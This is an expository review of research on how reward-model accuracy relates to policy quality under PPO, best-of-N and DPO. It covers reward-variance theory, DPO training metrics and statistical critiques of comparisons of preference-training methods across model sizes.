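The benchmark identified very poor reward models, but above a score of about 50 it stopped predicting the result of PPO. Among the nine matching reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result was −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one (60.2 against 59.8).

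The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO against them barely improved the policy. A second KL coefficient gave the same pattern. It is unclear why the mismatch between these reward models and the policy matters so much, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. In a separate test, reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family relatively high, so a reward model from another family may reward the wrong features in the policy's responses.

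Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own model rather than download the reward model itself. Many experiments with small models instead train a Qwen or Pythia policy against whichever public reward model ranks highest.

### Why PPO is harder to predict

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that reward-model accuracy correlated less strongly with policy quality for PPO than for best-of-N. They made ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct by flipping different shares of the training labels, and each served as the gold model for the other nine. They measured how much of the gain from training on the gold reward a policy achieved when it trained on one of the other models instead. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share of the gain was 0.75 for best-of-N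 and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

These ten reward models differed only in their label noise, so accuracy was unusually likely to predict the outcome. Public reward models also differ in their base models, training data and scales.

One reason is that PPO can take the policy much further from the reference model, where overoptimization is more likely. Wen and colleagues found that the most informative test pairs for PPO contain a top response and a middling one, while those for best-of-N contain a middling response and a poor one. An accuracy score based mostly on easy pairs is therefore a poor predictor of the quality of the PPO-trained model. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only from 0.64 to 0.67.

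*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares 3-billion-parameter reward models on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model to score the results. Three of the reward models did about equally well under best-of-N, but under PPO the gold reward soon fell for two of them.

### Evidence from policies under a billion parameters

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built pairs of good responses in which only one fits what a particular user wants. They used six reward models to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with PPO, and had a 32-billion-parameter judge score the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy on these pairs and the outcome was 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-16. For two older personalised test sets, the correlation was at most 0.14.

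| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The untrained policy scored about 0.136, so PPO against two of the reward models made it worse. The KL coefficient was zero, which allows considerable overoptimization. InternLM2 1.8B ranked pairs barely better than chance, but it produced the second-best policy under both methods.

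Six reward models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. The rank correlation for PPO is 0.37, which a random ordering of six would match or exceed about a quarter of the time, and leaving out InternLM2 1.8B would raise it to 0.9. They defend their sample size by noting that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs per domain, but this makes each accuracy precise without adding reward models to the correlation.

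In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that high reward-model accuracy can be harmful. They trained T5 models of 60 to 770 million parameters to write long answers to factual questions, using rewards from many checkpoints of reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Moderately accurate checkpoints produced the best policies.

The evidence for a paradox is thin. The most accurate checkpoints were right only 69% to 77% of the time, and the reward models that judged the final policies were about as accurate, at 70% to 78%. Picking the best result from a large grid of checkpoints and training steps also favours results that were good by chance. Chen, Zhu and colleagues list their use of a single dataset, policy family and reward-model architecture as limitations. Their results also show that, for relevance and completeness, the reward models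 that trained the best policies gave more varied rewards than the most accurate ones did.

### A worked example of reward variance

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt with equal probability, and their true qualities are 0, 0.5 and 1. Two reward models score them:

| True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

Reward model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model B ranks the worst answer above the middling one, so its accuracy is 67%.

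With $\beta = 0.1$, A's scores give the answers weights $e^{r/\beta}$ of 1, 1.11 and 1.22 in the ideal policy. The three answers stay almost equally likely, and the expected quality rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. B's scores give weights of 2.7, 1 and about 22,000, so the policy almost always gives the best answer and its expected quality is close to 1.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them. The variance of the scores is 0.00007 for A and 0.20 for B.

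Best-of-N reverses the result when N is small, because it uses only the order of the scores. With two samples, the expected quality is 0.72 with A and 0.61 with B, because B scores the worst answer above the middling one, so the worst is chosen when those are the two sampled.

### Why low variance slows learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into a theory. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the current policy gives to a prompt:

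$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The same reward model can therefore have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

Variance matters because reinforcement learning compares each response with the average. In the simplest kind of policy, every response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more probable. Without a KL penalty, one small training step changes the logit of response $y$ in proportion to

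$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. If every likely response scores close to the average, all these changes are tiny. In the worked example, the push towards the best answer is 0.0033 under reward model A and 0.21 under B, about 63 times as strong.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt[3]{v}$, where $v$ is the starting policy's reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward used in training, and for any model that generates text token by token. The hard part of the proof is showing that the gradient, which is small when the variance is low, can't grow quickly. It can't because low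 variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small.

They also prove that, for the simple kind of policy with one logit per response, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while some almost entirely inaccurate one raises it quickly. This holds for any starting policy. The accurate model is slow because it gives nearly equal scores to every response the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model is fast because it scores one good response far above the rest, though it gets the order of the others wrong. With 1,000 possible responses, such a model could rank only 999 of the 499,500 pairs correctly, or 0.2%, and still train the policy to give that one good response.

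Their last theorem shows that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. They construct two reward models and two groups of starting policies, all with the same true reward. Training with the first reward model is fast for one group and arbitrarily slow for the other, and the second reward model has the opposite effect. This happens because each reward model singles out a different good response, and each group of policies hardly ever writes one of the two.

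These theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps, and they show what can happen without establishing how common it is. They don't imply that accurate reward models tend to have low variance, and high variance alone doesn't ensure that the policy improves.

### Tests with Pythia and Llama policies

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia after SFT. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs generated by the policy and pairs from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order.

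| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| All pairs from UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The policies were trained with RLOO, a relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures cover only six reward models, including one built to be accurate but to improve policies slowly, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

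In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and sometimes fell, so accuracy matters more the longer the policy trains. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

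Razin and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies of up to 3 billion parameters against four public reward models, which scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on the first RewardBench. The best reward model varied with the policy. The lowest-scoring model's rewards had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not in the true reward, because its rankings were poor.

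*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies 4-billion-parameter language models that act as judges and supply the reward for policies of the same size. Its results depend on when training stops. With a judge that reasons in writing and had received extra training, the policy peaked at a rating of 803 on the paper's gold scale. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge. In another comparison, the most accurate judge checkpoint did not produce the strongest policy.

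### What rescaling repairs

Reward model A looks easy to fix by rescaling its scores. Multiplying them by 50 gives 0, 0.5 and 1, and raises the ideal policy's expected quality from 0.53 to 0.997. This has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 50. Many training programs normalise rewards for this reason, and any comparison of reward models at one value of $\beta$ should do the same, because otherwise the results partly reflect the models' arbitrary units.

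Rescaling can't change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, however, and high variance helps only if the best answer scores well above the others. Suppose a reward model scores the three answers 0, 0.99 and 1. It ranks them perfectly and has a slightly higher variance than B, but the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ splits its probability almost evenly between the middling answer and the best one. The expected quality is 0.76, both before and after normalising the scores to B's variance.

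Using a single scale for the whole dataset also does not remove differences between prompts. If a reward model separates answers clearly on coding questions but barely on advice, the policy will still learn little about advice. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale, and the variances still ranged from 0.11 to 0.63.

GRPO usually goes further and divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. Scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 then have the same effect as 0, 0.5 and 1, which repairs A on this prompt. But if the three answers were equally good and the small differences were noise, the policy would learn from that noise as strongly as from real differences in quality. Rescaling by a positive number also can't correct a wrong ranking.

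### Errors that do no harm

Reward model B's mistake in the worked example was harmless because both misranked answers scored below the average of 0.37 and training made both less likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to distinguish such mistakes from damaging ones. Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces also have little effect.

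Some reward-model errors speed up learning. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The training-step formula then gives a push towards the mediocre response about 26 times as strong as the push towards the best one, because the policy generates the mediocre response much more often. The policy can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives that response −1 prevents this.

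Shang and colleagues used this to design a new accuracy measure, which does not count a misranked pair as an error if the wrongly preferred response scores below the policy's average reward. By this measure, reward model B is 100% accurate. They tested the measure with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

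The same problem can affect rewards from a checking program. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two IFBench constraints. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. In some other cases partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the better design depends on what the model can already do before training.

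### The accuracy that DPO runs log

DPO training programs usually report "reward accuracy" and "reward margin" during training. Both use DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. The reward margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

The logged reward margin and accuracy are based on changes from the reference model, so they can be high while the policy still favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. After some training, these are −61 and −56. The chosen response lost 1 nat and the rejected one lost 6, so the margin is 5 nats times $\beta$, or 0.5 with $\beta = 0.1$. The pair counts as correct because the margin is positive. But the policy is still about 148 times as likely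 to write the rejected response as the chosen one, and the chosen one has become less likely than before.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. They also trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's pairs. When Pythia's validation loss was at its lowest, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because margins widened on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

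The DPO loss explains why. Let $c$ be the reference model's log probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only when the margin, before multiplying by $\beta$, reaches $c$ nats. In terms of the loss on that pair, this means

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. In the example, $c$ is 10 and the loss has to fall to 0.31, but it has only reached 0.47. If $c$ were 50, as it can be for long responses, the loss would have to fall to 0.007, and training normally stops long before that.

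Ranking accuracy can be low even when DPO has worked. Each additional token lowers the probability of the whole response, so a long, good response is often less probable than a short, bad one. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which partly explains why four 7-billion-parameter models scored only 40% to 42% on one dataset. Correcting for length raised their scores to 53% to 54%. In the example above, DPO made real progress without changing the order, cutting the rejected response's advantage from a factor of 22,000 to 148. Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

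Reward accuracy is more informative on held-out pairs than on training pairs, though label noise limits how high it can go. The margin is harder to interpret because it is proportional to $\beta$. The same 5-nat change gives a margin of 0.5 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.05 at $\beta = 0.01$, so margins from runs with different $\beta$ aren't comparable.

None of these measures replaces sampling from the policy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and, throughout the run, had GPT-4 judge its responses to 500 training prompts against a baseline's. At first the win rate and the ranking accuracy rose together. As the policy moved further from the reference model, the win rate fell while the ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving.

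## Comparisons of methods and model sizes

Researchers can check whether the best method for a small model is also the best for a larger one only by training the same methods at several sizes and keeping everything else equal. Few studies have done this. Li's March 2026 comparison is the widest so far, and its ranking of methods appears to reverse as the models grow.

### A reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

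Li ran every method in one codebase, so runs at the same model size differed mainly in the loss. SFT trained the model to imitate the worked solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while the preference methods used pairs built from the model's own attempts. Besides DPO and IPO, the comparison includes KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The table gives the share of 1,319 test problems that each model answered correctly in the expected format.

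| GSM8K accuracy | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | Not run | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run | Not run |

SimPO has the lowest score of these methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the highest at 7 billion. SFT falls from well ahead of DPO at 1.5 billion to barely better than no training at 7 billion. Li concludes that rankings at 3 billion parameters or fewer do not predict results at 7 billion.

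A second experiment compared plain DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each. Only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

Both results would be important to anyone who develops methods on small models, but they come from a narrow setting. All the models were Instruct versions, the training data covered one kind of mathematics problem, and none of the tests measured instruction-following.

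### How much of the reversal is answer format

The drop at 3 billion parameters is the first sign that the scores in the table depend on more than mathematical ability, since a 3-billion-parameter model should not be three times worse at arithmetic than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Strict matching counts an answer only if it appears in a set format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scores 10.7% under strict matching but 62.9% under flexible extraction, which also accepts a number in other places.

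Li gives both scores for some of the original runs:

| Strict / flexible | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7% / 55.6% | 18.0% / 44.3% | 76.4% / 80.3% |
| DPO | 51.2% / 49.8% | 16.5% / 42.9% | 83.9% / 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.4% / 52.3% | Not run | 81.4% / 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.7% / 51.2% | Not reported | 80.2% / 82.5% |
| SimPO | 43.4% / 43.1% | 6.9% / 40.6% | 85.8% / 81.0% |

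SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters depends on how answers are extracted. With flexible extraction, it comes fourth of five and DPO comes first. Flexible extraction usually takes the last number in a response, so it too can miss a correct answer, even a well-formatted one, if the model goes on to mention another number. That may be why SimPO scores lower on this more lenient measure.

At 3 billion parameters, whether training helped depends on the measure. SFT and DPO raised strict accuracy by several points but lowered flexible accuracy by about 20 points. Li attributes DPO's 68-point rise between 3 and 7 billion parameters to scale, but much of it must reflect answer format, since the smaller model could already solve most of the problems before SFT or DPO.

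SimPO's 2.0-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is also small for a test of this length. A score of 84% on 1,319 problems has a standard error of 1.0 point. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.4 points, or somewhat less because both models answer the same problems.

SFT was the best of the five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion under both strict and flexible scoring, so this part of the reversal does not depend on the measure. A plausible reason is that the larger Instruct model already solved three-quarters of the problems, so it had little to gain from imitating the dataset's short solutions.

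Li also reports that the ranking changed on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where SimPO rose from last to second at 1.5 billion parameters. All the methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, with a standard error of about 0.6 points each, so this ranking is noise. On three tests of general knowledge and common sense, the trained models scored within half a point of one another. Unsurprisingly, brief training on grade-school mathematics did not change those abilities.

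### One run per method at 7 billion parameters

The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes updated every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the reversal could come from LoRA rather than from model size. To check, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found almost no difference.

This check provides limited evidence because it was run at the size where format problems dominate the scores, and nobody ran full fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters. Some of the agreement is also suspicious, because different training runs rarely get exactly the same number of problems right. SimPO scored 6.90% with LoRA, with full fine-tuning and in a later rerun, and SFT's original run scored 18.04% with both methods.

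A bug also kept the code from passing the random seed to the tool that shuffles the training data, so runs with different seeds saw the same examples in the same order and produced identical models. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. After fixing the bug, Li repeated those runs and got 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%, with individual runs between 36.9% and 41.1%.

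Li found the bug, published it and reran the methods at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Li did not repeat the runs at 7 billion, where the ranking reverses, so there is effectively one run per method at that size. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs with working seeds differed by 4 points, twice SimPO's lead at 7 billion.

### What five seeds can detect

The finding that no variant beats DPO needs the same scrutiny. ORPO, a variant that uses no reference model, scored highest, at 53.9%, against 49.8% for plain DPO. This 4.1-point gap had a p-value of 0.013, which would normally count as significant.

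With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if all the methods were equally good. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. ORPO's result was not significant at the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

The correction reduces the risk of false discoveries, but with so few runs it also makes real effects more likely to be missed. Cohen's $d$ measures the size of an effect relative to random variation, as the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation between runs. ORPO's $d$ was 2.5. According to the paper, five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a $d$ of 0.8, but the actual chance is about 20% without the correction and lower with it.

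| Threshold | Smallest $d$ that five seeds detect 80% of the time | Seeds per method needed for $d = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 2.0 | About 26 |
| 0.0026 | About 3.4 | Nearly 50 |

With the variation seen here, a $d$ of 3.4 is roughly 6 to 8 points of accuracy. If ORPO really is 4 points better than DPO, this experiment would fail to detect it more often than not. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about 1 to 7 points. The sweep therefore rules out very large gains from changing the loss with these settings, but it can't show that the variants are equivalent.

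Even this calculation assumes that the five seeds gave five different runs. Twelve of the 20 methods had identical final losses across all their seeds, presumably because of the shuffling bug. The evaluation always took the most probable next token, so identical models should give identical answers. The source of the spread in those methods' scores is therefore unclear.

The corrected reruns give some evidence that the choice of loss affects scores. At 1.5 billion parameters, all three IPO runs scored higher than all three DPO runs, by 3.2 points on average. Three runs per loss is weak evidence, but it counts against Li's estimate that the choice of loss changes scores by about one point.

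### SimPO's settings

SimPO's poor showing at small sizes has a simpler possible explanation than scale. The method's loss, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024), is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. The loss compares the average log probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses, which removes the advantage that short responses have in total probability. The target margin $\gamma$ is how much the chosen response's average should exceed the rejected response's after both are multiplied by $\beta$.

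*SimPO* describes tuning as crucial and gives a search range of 2.0 to 2.5 for $\beta$ and 0.3 to 1.6 for $\gamma$. PyTorch's documentation of the loss lists a default $\beta$ of 2.0. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, although Li's paper describes the variants' settings as published defaults. A $\beta$ of 0.1 is normal for DPO, where it multiplies log probabilities summed over the whole response. SimPO averages them over the tokens, so it needs a much larger $\beta$ for a similar effect.

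To reach the target margin, the average log-probability per token of the chosen response must exceed that of the rejected response by $\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the difference is 0.25 nats per token, so a typical token in the chosen response must be 1.3 times as probable as a typical token in the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference is 5 nats, or 148 times as probable, which no realistic policy would reach.

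The setting also changes how much the policy learns from each pair, because a pair's influence on the update is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the averages.

| Weight on the pair | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response behind by 1 nat per token | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Chosen response ahead by 1 nat per token | 0.18 | 0.60 |

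With the recommended $\beta$, a pair that the policy ranks wrongly counts five times as much as one it ranks correctly by the same distance. With $\beta = 0.1$ the two count almost equally, so training keeps pushing apart pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. SimPO also has no reference model to restrain the policy. *ξ-DPO* (2026) explains that SimPO is so sensitive to $\beta$ because $\beta$ sets both the size of the updates and how strongly the loss suppresses well-separated pairs.

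SimPO's 11.5-point deficit at 1.5 billion parameters was measured with an unusual $\beta$. This doesn't prove that SimPO would have done well with a better value. SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters under strict scoring with the same $\beta$, so its sensitivity to $\beta$ may vary with model size or with the use of LoRA.

### Eight losses, each with its own tuning

A comparison is fairer when each method uses the settings that suit it. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses this way in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, on chat rather than mathematics. They trained base versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on a public set of conversations and then on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. For nearly every method, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ with several learning rates.

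The losses are either pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, adding 3 to both leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, while a pointwise loss now has to push down a rejected score of 4. The table shows each method's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

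| Method | Type | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43% | 26.82% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24% | 28.18% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.67% | 28.25% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56% | 27.65% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.63% | 20.82% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62% | 23.19% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36% | 23.15% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33% | 23.21% |

At 3 billion parameters, the eight methods are within 1.1 points of one another, and each score has a standard error of about half a point. At 8 billion, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one, and the average gap between the groups is 5.1 points. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model shows the same split.

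The results show no reversal as large as Li's, but the 3-billion-parameter model mostly fails to separate the methods. Its results put 17 of the 28 possible pairs of methods (61%) in the same order as the 8-billion-parameter results, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The difference between types of loss was a more reliable finding than the exact ranking. The order matched for 14 of the 16 pairs with one method from each group, but for only three of the 12 pairs within a group, though most of the differences within groups are smaller than the error in the scores.

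Results on the other benchmarks were broadly similar. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise group led by 1.4 points at 3 billion parameters and 4.9 at 8 billion. On MT-Bench, the groups were equal at the smaller size and differed by 0.25 points at the larger.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on shifting the overall level of scores for each prompt, which doesn't affect the ranking. If a task is very hard for a model, it lacks the capacity to learn the difficult pairs under either type of loss, and if the task is easy, it has capacity to spare. The two types of loss would therefore perform differently only at intermediate difficulty. In a toy experiment with tiny networks, they found a clear gap with three hidden units and a much smaller one with a single unit or more than four. Their summarisation results also fit this explanation, since seven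 of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons on that easier task, even at 3 billion parameters.

This account is reasonable, but it was developed partly after the results were known, and nobody can say in advance which model size counts as "in between" for a new task. On mathematics with Qwen 2.5 base models, the groups performed comparably at 7 billion parameters but differed at 14 billion. A comparison at 8 billion parameters would have shown the difference on chat but could have missed it on mathematics.

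The mathematics experiment also tuned SimPO, whose best $\beta$ was 20, the largest value tried and 200 times the value Li used. SimPO still scored lower than DPO on GSM8K, with 78.9% against 83.0% at 7 billion parameters and 85.9% against 87.3% at 14 billion. These results support Li's finding that SimPO is worse than DPO on such problems, but they do not support the size of the gap Li reported or Li's ranking of SimPO first at 7 billion.

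Tuning mattered more than the choice between most methods. ORPO originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage, and in that form it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 at 8 billion parameters. When Gorbatovski and colleagues gave it a separate SFT stage, as DPO has, it scored 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. On summarisation, tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points. A new method's published lead over DPO can easily come from such differences in training stages or tuning. In January 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* still reported that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO, and recommended it as the default for its balance of simplicity, stability and performance. In the tuned comparison at 8 billion parameters, SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points, about the standard error of either score.

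### Seventeen algorithms on one small model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, kept the model size fixed and covered more methods. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, an open model from Google, with 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and responding to prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. With each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings. They picked the best runs by reward and overlap with reference summaries, then had a 7-billion-parameter Gemma compare those runs' responses to 200 prompts with the SFT model's.

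| Win rate over SFT | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Deep Q-network | 35% | 42% |

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is a simple method related to PPO. Best-of-N cloning trains the policy to imitate the best of several samples. The "DPO" here is an online version that collects new preference pairs during training, so its result is only weak evidence of how standard DPO performs.

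Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge is right 70% of the time. If its errors are random, a true win rate $p$ appears as

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

Because of the judge's errors, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 54%. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a measured 54% can't be distinguished from the 50% expected with no improvement. The sample size was chosen to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a true win rate of 60%, 200 prompts would be enough with a perfect judge, but about 1,200 are needed with this one.

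If the judge's errors were random, the formula would also cap apparent win rates at 70%, yet GRPO appears to win 75% of the time. The five scores of 69% in the table would each imply a true win rate of 97.5%, which isn't believable. The judge may be more than 70% accurate, because errors in the human labels used to test a judge make it look worse than it is. Or its errors may tend to favour the trained policies. The judge and the reward model are both Gemma models, so the judge may share some of the biases that the policies learned to exploit.

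The differences among the leading algorithms are within the margin of error, since the gap between two such win rates has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The deep Q-network, a method developed for video games, clearly failed, and IPO's two results clearly differ, by 18 points. The abstract lists IPO among the consistently top-performing algorithms, but on dialogue it did no better than SFT. The ranking of algorithms can therefore change from one task to another even when the model stays the same.

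Spangher and colleagues warn that some runs earned artificially high rewards after the policy had collapsed into repeating itself. In one of their examples of bad output, the model should have summarised a post about a troubled relationship but instead wrote "increa" dozens of times. Win rates help catch such failures because they compare the policy's text with the SFT model's, but the reward had already helped determine which runs were compared this way.

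Most algorithms did best with the lowest learning rate in the main sweep. Even lower rates might have worked better, and might have helped some algorithms more than others. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on a single algorithm could produce better results than their broad survey.

### What pretraining experiments add

Developers have more experience with small trial runs in pretraining, where they usually use them to choose a dataset for training a large model. The evidence from these runs is indirect because it concerns datasets rather than preference losses, but it covers many more comparisons.

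In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 datasets with models of 70 to 125 million parameters and checked the rankings on models of up to 1 billion. They tuned the larger models separately for each dataset, as a developer would. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates, and rose above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. In one case, a slight increase in the small model's learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same dataset.

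A single training step shows why. With learning rate $\eta$, the change in test loss is approximately

$$-\eta\, a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 c$$

where $a$ measures how well the dataset's gradient lines up with the test data's, and $c$ measures the curvature in the direction of the step. Suppose one dataset has $a = 1$ and $c = 10$, and another has $a = 0.8$ and $c = 2$. At $\eta = 0.01$ the first lowers the loss more, by 0.0095 against 0.0079. At $\eta = 0.1$ the second does, by 0.07 against 0.05. A shared learning rate looks fair, but it favours whichever dataset happens to suit it.

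The warning about shared settings applies to preference training, and to Li's design in particular, but the proposed remedy of a tiny learning rate would not work here. DPO and IPO both start with a margin of zero on every pair, where each loss weights all pairs equally, so their first updates point in the same direction. They differ only once the policy has moved, so a tiny learning rate would erase the difference that the experimenter wants to measure. This shared starting point may also partly explain why so many DPO variants end up with similar results after short training.

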